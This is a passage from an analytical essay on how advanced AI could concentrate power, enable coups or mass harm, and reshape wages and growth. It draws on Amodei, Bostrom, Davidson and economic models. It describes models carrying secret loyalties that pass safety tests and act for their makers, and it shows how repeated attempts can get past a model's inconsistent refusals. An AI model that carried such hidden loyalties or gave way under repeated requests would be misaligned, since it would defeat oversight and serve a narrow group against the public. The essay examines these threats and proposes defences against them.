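Critics object to who is making the proposal as well as to what it contains. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. An independent regulator could answer part of this objection, but it would need its own staff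 and computing power to check what the companies told it.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He wants an international agreement that covers human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

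A parliamentary committee asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Principles may be easier for governments to agree on than detailed rules, but they leave open what counts as control. A person who approves a decision every 29 seconds is formally in charge of a million agents, but to have useful control they would also need enough time to understand the decisions and the power to refuse them.

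## Power and danger when a few people command the capacity

Even if engineers made artificial systems obedient, whoever commanded a million of them would have great power. In the past, rulers and company heads could do little on a large scale without the help of many people, and those people could refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

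### The power to refuse

If a plot needs 500 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7%. If AI takes over 480 of the jobs, leaving 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. Real plots can survive a few refusals, and people are more likely to refuse when others do, but in either case the plotters are safer with fewer human helpers.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they rely on people, and many people will not commit certain cruelties. He worries most about four uses of AI: autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice.

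Surveillance is one kind of work that could become cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. If a person's recorded speech and messages came to 20,000 tokens a day, a model could read them for 16 cents. Doing this for 10 million people would cost about $580 million a year, which many governments could afford, and a state would probably run a cheaper model of its own. It would still need police to make arrests, unless machines did that too.

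AI systems can also refuse orders, but copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. Among a million soldiers, some will object to almost any atrocity, whereas whoever trains the model largely decides whether any of a million copies will object. Refusals also have to be consistent. If a model refuses an unlawful order 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 44 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one copy to comply. A fresh copy, unlike an officer, would not remember the earlier attempts.

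### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that AI that surpasses people at the work a coup requires could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and would then need no human supporters. The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its safety tests and serve the army that bought it, then act for the company head when needed. If it also helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A few executives or officials might also have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

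How a coup would happen depends partly on how far the armed forces have automated. Autonomous weapons might follow a leader's illegal orders, be secretly built to serve a particular person or group, or be hacked. A group without an army could build its own weapons, or use AI to win over human soldiers and weaken courts and elections from within. It might not need to control most of the army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest did not intervene.

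The argument about replacing people with AI depends on automation that hasn't happened yet. An AI that falls short of professionals on almost three in five freelance projects can't do the work of a ministry's staff, let alone an army's. Exclusive access is a more immediate concern, because developers already use new models before anyone else can. The risk of secret loyalties is harder to judge. The people who build a secret loyalty into an AI could expose it, but fewer people should need to know about it as AI does more of the research.

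Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to enforce that rule even against their own executives. They recommend auditing for secret loyalties, maintaining strong security, and giving several institutions access to the best systems, so that no group is far ahead of those meant to check it. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers.

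Using several suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to. If each of three suppliers' systems has a 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. If a small force is enough for a coup, the other two systems must be able to stop the compromised one. The refusal rule seems more valuable because it would restore some of the protection that human helpers provided. However, it is only as strong as the controls on who can retrain the model.

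### Who holds the chips and the models

A few companies already control a large share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
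| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. Epoch AI estimates 7 million worker equivalents on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 per chip. At that rate, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of OpenAI's compute would have commanded about 250,000 worker equivalents for tasks the model could do. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability.

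OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Google alone owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers also rent from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

Developers have sometimes released their strongest models to a select group first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted the model to organisations such as the US government because it was so good at finding security flaws. The public version, Fable 5,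 came out in June.

The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The public therefore gets nearly the same general ability as approved organisations, but less access to the most dangerous skills. Anthropic's engineers used both versions before release to complete software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible.

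A two-month head start gives a developer only a modest advantage at the present pace of progress. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as its rivals' models can. If progress were ten times as fast, the same head start would let it handle tasks 24 times as long. Ord warns that self-improvement could in this way widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

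### What still restrains them

Someone plotting to seize power with AI that does the work of a million people would still need factories to make drones, electricity to run the chips, and guards for the buildings. A developer that rents its chips is especially exposed, because a court could order the cloud company to switch them off. Banks could also freeze its accounts. Amodei, who runs an AI company, considers such companies less dangerous than states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious.

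These limits are much weaker against a head of state, who already commands soldiers, police and weapons. A court order also depends on people to enforce it. The physical bottlenecks should therefore delay an ambitious company executive longer than an ambitious president, particularly one whose army already has autonomous weapons. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that operating them would require too few "fingers on the button". He thinks branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee powerful AI.

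Rivals might also restrain one another. Amodei accepts that other countries could use their own drones against drones and better security against hacking, but only if they had comparably powerful AI. He therefore thinks democracies should stay ahead, and wants them to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, whose ruling party he considers the greatest threat. That policy would hold back some of his company's competitors, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

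Even a balance of power between countries would not protect people from their own governments. Two autocracies with equally good AI could deter each other while each repressed its own citizens, who would have no comparable AI.

### Destruction by individuals and small groups

Wider access would reduce some of these dangers, but it would give more people the means to do mass harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept such a simple method secret for long, and banning the materials would have been almost impossible. Bostrom regards it as luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

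Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means at least that 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. Motives also vary so widely that some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

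The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could release something that killed billions, a single success would be a global catastrophe.

Amodei applies this reasoning to AI and is most concerned about biology. Few people now have the skill to cause a pandemic, and those who do usually have careers and stable lives that give them strong reasons not to. He fears that AI could remove this protection by guiding an unskilled but malicious person through the work.

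An example with invented numbers shows why the number of capable people matters. If one person in 10 million would attempt such an attack in a given year, and only 30,000 people had the skill, we would expect about one attempt every 330 years. If AI gave the skill to a billion people, we would expect 100 attempts a year. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still let through an average of one a year.

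The real numbers could be much lower. In mid-2025, language models might have been doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas, according to Anthropic's measurements, but a very small chance would still be very small after that increase. Amodei himself says the best objection is that disturbed people may not want to use a weapon that could infect them, or may lack the patience for months of work. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years. AI can supply knowledge and advice but not materials such as enriched uranium, so the danger should grow fastest where the main obstacle is a lack of skill.

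A company can try to block dangerous requests. Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and stop answers related to biological weapons. For some models, they make up nearly 5% of inference costs. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs, and thinks binding rules for biological risks may soon be justified.

Bostrom considers more drastic remedies. He sees little promise in stopping technological progress or changing everyone's motives, which leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. He writes that a general defence against inventions of this kind would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. This conflicts with Amodei's view that mass surveillance of a country's own people is illegitimate even in a democracy. Such a system would also give whoever ran it the tool that an aspiring dictator needs. More targeted measures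 avoid part of this conflict. For example, a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it.

### Everyone multiplied, or only one side

Whether a multiplier gives someone power over others depends on who else has it. Suppose two firms with ten workers each compete for one contract, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total work put into the bids.

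| Who gets 100 times the labour | Work by firm A | Work by firm B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Only A | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

When both firms' capacity is multiplied, neither gains an advantage over the other, though the client may receive much better bids. The relative gain decides contracts, as it does elections and wars. If the firms were looking for a cure for the same disease, the absolute gain would matter, and both could benefit from a hundredfold gain even if only one of them had it.

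Relative gains also determine whether one person could challenge a state. By the same formula, a person with a million worker equivalents has a 91% chance of beating an agency of 100,000 ordinary people. If AI also gives each of the agency's staff a million worker equivalents, the person's chance falls to 1 in 100,001. The strongest reason to doubt that AI will make lone individuals as powerful as governments is that it could multiply the capacity of government staff too. The formula assumes that the contest has one winner and that effort on either side counts equally, though effort spent on attack and defence often doesn't.

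### When equal gains help the attacker

An attacker may need only one success, so a defender has to stop every attempt. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a single attempt, and AI then makes 100 independent attempts possible. If the defence also becomes 100 times as good, cutting the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the overall chance of at least one success stays at about 1%. But if the defence relies on people installing updates or factories making equipment, the same hundredfold gain in thinking might only halve the chance per attempt, to 0.5%, and the overall chance would rise to 39%.

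In biology, the time needed to respond makes this worse. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised among large numbers of people. If cases double every four days and a response takes 80 days, one case will have become about a million by then. If AI removes 20 days of analysis, leaving 60, there will be about 33,000. That would save many lives, but it wouldn't prevent the outbreak.

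Equal gains can also make it more tempting to strike first. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, largely from submarines that the other side can't find. Bostrom describes a world in which finding them is easy, so each side fears an attack and has a reason to strike first. Amodei thinks powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines. If both sides gained that ability together, both would be less safe even though neither had gained an advantage over the other.

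In computer security, defenders have some advantages. Once the owner of a program fixes a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however many agents the attacker has. Owners can also search their own code for flaws before they release it. Amodei thinks defence has a better chance of keeping up here than in biology, although attackers have already used AI in large-scale espionage. The number of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew slowly in early 2026, which is consistent with his view, but people still have to install the fixes.

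### Altman's prediction of power for everyone

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more optimistic about wide access. In *Three Observations* (2025), he predicted that within a decade everyone on earth might accomplish more than the most impactful person alive in 2025 could, and that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as all of humanity had in 2025. He thinks the other likely path is that authoritarian governments control people through mass surveillance, so he favours giving individuals more power even if that means giving up some safety.

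Dividing the world's chips equally gives a rough test of the second prediction. At the end of 2025 there was one H100-equivalent in operation for every 500 people. If all these chips ran models, at about 15 worker equivalents per chip, there would be one worker equivalent for every 35 people. Ten years of tenfold annual growth in effective compute would raise this to about 280 million worker equivalents per person. With fourfold annual growth, roughly what cheaper AI would provide if spending stayed level, it would be about 30,000. Both figures are far below 8 billion, but even the lower one would give each person a larger workforce than most companies have.

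The prediction about impact is more plausible for absolute gains than for relative ones. Perhaps everyone could design a medicine or write software that only a large organisation could have produced in 2025. But many of the most impactful people have power because they hold positions, such as a presidency, that others can't hold at the same time, and giving every candidate better advice doesn't create more of those positions.

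Altman acknowledges that equality won't follow automatically, and mentions giving everyone a "compute budget". In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He promises that OpenAI will resist concentration and says that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. He also expects OpenAI may sometimes have to give people less power for the sake of resilience.

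The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that this choice leaves out a market with many competing providers. On Altman's account, OpenAI could remain a central provider and still say it spreads power, because its users would have access. But a provider can raise prices, refuse requests or close accounts, so its users' power depends on its permission. Competition would help, since users could go to another company if one turned them away.

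Even if everyone paid the same price, the rich would have more power because they could buy more work. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If a day's work took 2.7 million tokens, as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 implies, $1,000 would buy about nine working days and a billion dollars would buy about 37,000 working years, ignoring the cost of input. Giving everyone a compute budget would raise the minimum available to each person, but it would do little to narrow the gap unless the budget was very large or the rich faced a limit.

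Publishing a model's weights would spread control more widely than selling access. Nobody could withdraw the model from a dissident or a small country, though either would still need chips to run it. But anyone with the weights could try to remove the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos, and the developer could never recall the model.

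## Work, incomes and growth when labour can be copied

Someone who can buy thousands of years of work from a model doesn't need to hire people to do it. A shortage of workers is one of the main limits on what an economy produces. A country that builds more factories must find people to run them, and it can't double its population in a year. The supply of chips can grow that quickly. OpenAI's spending on compute, for example, rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI concludes that if AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they do now.

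In 2025, OpenAI could probably run the equivalent of 7 million workers. Even if they could have done any job, they would have added only 0.2% to the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers. But if their number doubled every year, they would match the human workforce in nine years. At 4.6-fold growth a year, they would match it in about four years, and two years later there would be around 20 of them for each human worker.

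### A hundred times as many AI workers

The effect on output depends on whether AI can do every task or only most of them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy as a large number of small tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some equally well.

In a small example of the model, an economy has 100 equally important tasks, ten people and AI equivalent to 90 workers, so each task has one worker. The AI workforce then grows a hundredfold, to the equivalent of 9,000 workers. If AI can do every task, the 9,010 workers spread out evenly, about 90 to a task, and output rises about 90-fold.

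If AI can do only 90 of the tasks, each of those now has 100 workers, but the other 10 still have one person each. Output rises by a factor of (0.9 × 100^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the table, everyone earns what one more worker like them would add to output.

| | AI can do every task | AI can do 90%, elasticity 0.5 | AI can do 90%, elasticity 0.3 |
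|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 90 times | 9.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Each person's pay | Unchanged | 84 times | 27 times |
| People's share of income (10% at the start) | 0.1% | 92% | Almost 100% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers could raise output at most tenfold, which is Amdahl's law applied to an economy.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". He points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Even so, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist reads his essay as a case for only modest extra growth in the medium term.

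Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would add 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1% at the 0.3 they prefer. Cognitive work as a whole makes up roughly a third of GDP by their estimate. Unlimited cognitive work would increase output by just under a fifth at 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would multiply it by 3.4 at 0.75. The calculation leaves out any discoveries the machines might make.

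Jones and Tonetti base a fuller version of their model, which includes discoveries, on the history of automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in various industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. They mainly estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

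If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, the model's growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than at today's growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a March 2026 draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040.

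Even a small share of tasks that always needed people would greatly limit long-run output and growth. If that share were 5%, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then settle at the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But in their slower simulation, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether some tasks would always need people.

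### When the last tasks go

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could explode much sooner. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models two feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

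Jones and Tonetti's model also produces a growth explosion once machines can do every task, so the two sides differ mainly over how soon AI will take over the tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, to need people for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The weakest part of the case for this forecast is its assumption that rapid progress on software tasks will carry over to physical ones.

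In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate stock of digital workers and doesn't let researchers concentrate on the bottleneck tasks. If pay for the last human tasks rose 84-fold, companies would have a strong reason to focus research on them, because a machine that could do even one would be very valuable. But high pay doesn't make a task possible to automate, and Coey acknowledges that suggesting these extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

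In 2021, before today's AI agents, Coefficient Giving judged growth of 30% a year plausible in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, because 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out an acceleration. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) thought regulation could prevent such growth, but probably only if countries cooperated over a long period.

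### Pay while people are scarce

In the example where AI can do 90% of tasks, people's pay rises because AI workers are plentiful and people are scarce. One more AI worker adds almost nothing to output, while one more person eases the shortage of human labour that limits it. Korinek and Suh show that this lasts only while the number of AI workers per person exceeds the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't. That ratio is 9 to 1 if AI can do 90% of tasks and 999 to 1 if it can do 99.9%.

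The next table changes only the share of tasks that AI can do, with ten people, 9,000 AI workers and an elasticity of 0.5 as before. The multiples are again relative to the economy with 90 AI workers.

| Tasks AI can do | Output | Each person's pay | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 times | 84 times | 92% |
| 95% | 29 times | 204 times | 71% |
| 99% | 84 times | 71 times | 8% |
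| 99.9% or more | 90 times | Unchanged | 0.1% |

Pay can therefore rise sharply and then lose all of the gain when AI learns the last few tasks, and workers would get little warning from their own pay. The example also assumes that anyone can move to the remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's version where skills differ, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers may earn more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value.

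They also simulate how pay might change over time. If AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, pay rises slightly and then collapses before automation is complete, finishing about 64% below its starting level with their numbers, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, pay collapses after about three. In another scenario, where AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of tasks remains, pay collapses at first and starts to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make people scarce again.

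Society could choose to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even once AI could do all work. A shortage of land or minerals would hold wages back, because it limits how much capital can accumulate and so how scarce labour can remain relative to capital.

### Pay when compute can replace anyone

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work, given enough compute. A person's pay then can't exceed the value of the compute that would do the same job, because an employer would have no reason to pay more. At Fable 5.2's price for output tokens, that compute would cost about $108 a day if a day's work takes as many tokens as it did with GPT-5.

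Pay need not fall to zero as compute gets cheaper, since the things compute produces would get cheaper too. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

That result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two start from different economies. Restrepo's economy before AGI contains no machines, while in Korinek and Suh's, machines already make workers more productive. After the collapse in their simulations, people earn exactly what they would have earned without any machines. People who left for a zone without AI could keep today's pay only if they took enough machines and land with them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for land.

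People might still do a good deal of work in Restrepo's model economy. Compute would take over the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, but it might be too valuable to spend on hospitality or live performance. Pay in those jobs would stay below the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker. If compute is scarce during the transition, pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful but developers lack better algorithms, workers could suddenly lose much of their income when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

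Workers' share of total income can fall even while their pay rises. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this happens when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is between 1 and about 3. Above that range, pay falls as well. New kinds of work could limit the decline in labour's share. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's simulated share settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks offset those lost. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful about new jobs, because these jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI, for example, combines planning, typing, reading and judging, each of which AI might learn.

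### Who keeps the gain

GPT-5 could do an hour's software work for at least $40 less than an engineer. Self-employed engineers who direct agents keep that saving for as long as they can charge the old price. Employers of salaried engineers keep it unless other firms compete for people who direct agents well. Once rival firms use the same agents, they cut prices and customers benefit. If chips are scarce, their owners can raise the price of compute and take most of the saving.

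The gain goes to whoever is hardest to replace. For some years that might be skilled workers who direct AI agents, but AI could learn to do that too. Korinek and Suh expect compute may earn very high returns at first, possibly for a long time, until companies have built enough of it. In Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do everything, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests either taxing that income to fund a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns.

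### Jobs in 2026

American employment figures show no collapse in the demand for labour so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

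The layoff count could be too high or too low, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI. Goldman does think AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

Young workers may feel the effect first, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit some of the same occupations, so AI's share of that fall is uncertain.

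None of this settles the dispute about growth, because both sides would expect small effects while AI still can't do most jobs from start to finish. Pay for particular tasks would be more informative. If weak links limit growth, pay should rise for the work that AI leaves to people, but only briefly if AI is about to take over that work too.

### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that nobody would miss their work in an economy run on compute. Strikes would then lose their force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence in this way without anyone seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have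 less reason to look after them. Competition adds pressure to replace people, because a company that keeps them in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't.

A government's dependence on its citizens could weaken if less of its tax revenue came from wages. A government that takes 30% of wages collects 18% of GDP if labour's share of income is 60%, but only 1.2% if that share is 4%. It would then depend far more on the owners of compute than on the rest of its citizens.

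The main reply is that people who stop working keep their votes and property. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support. If AI systems faithfully served the people who used them, ordinary voters could also get advice as good as a minister's, and could use it to notice and resist a loss of influence. But pensioners live in countries that still need most other adults to work. No country has tested whether voting rights survive when it needs almost nobody's labour. The reply is more convincing if people secure part-ownership of compute and legal protection for their political rights while strikes can still do damage.
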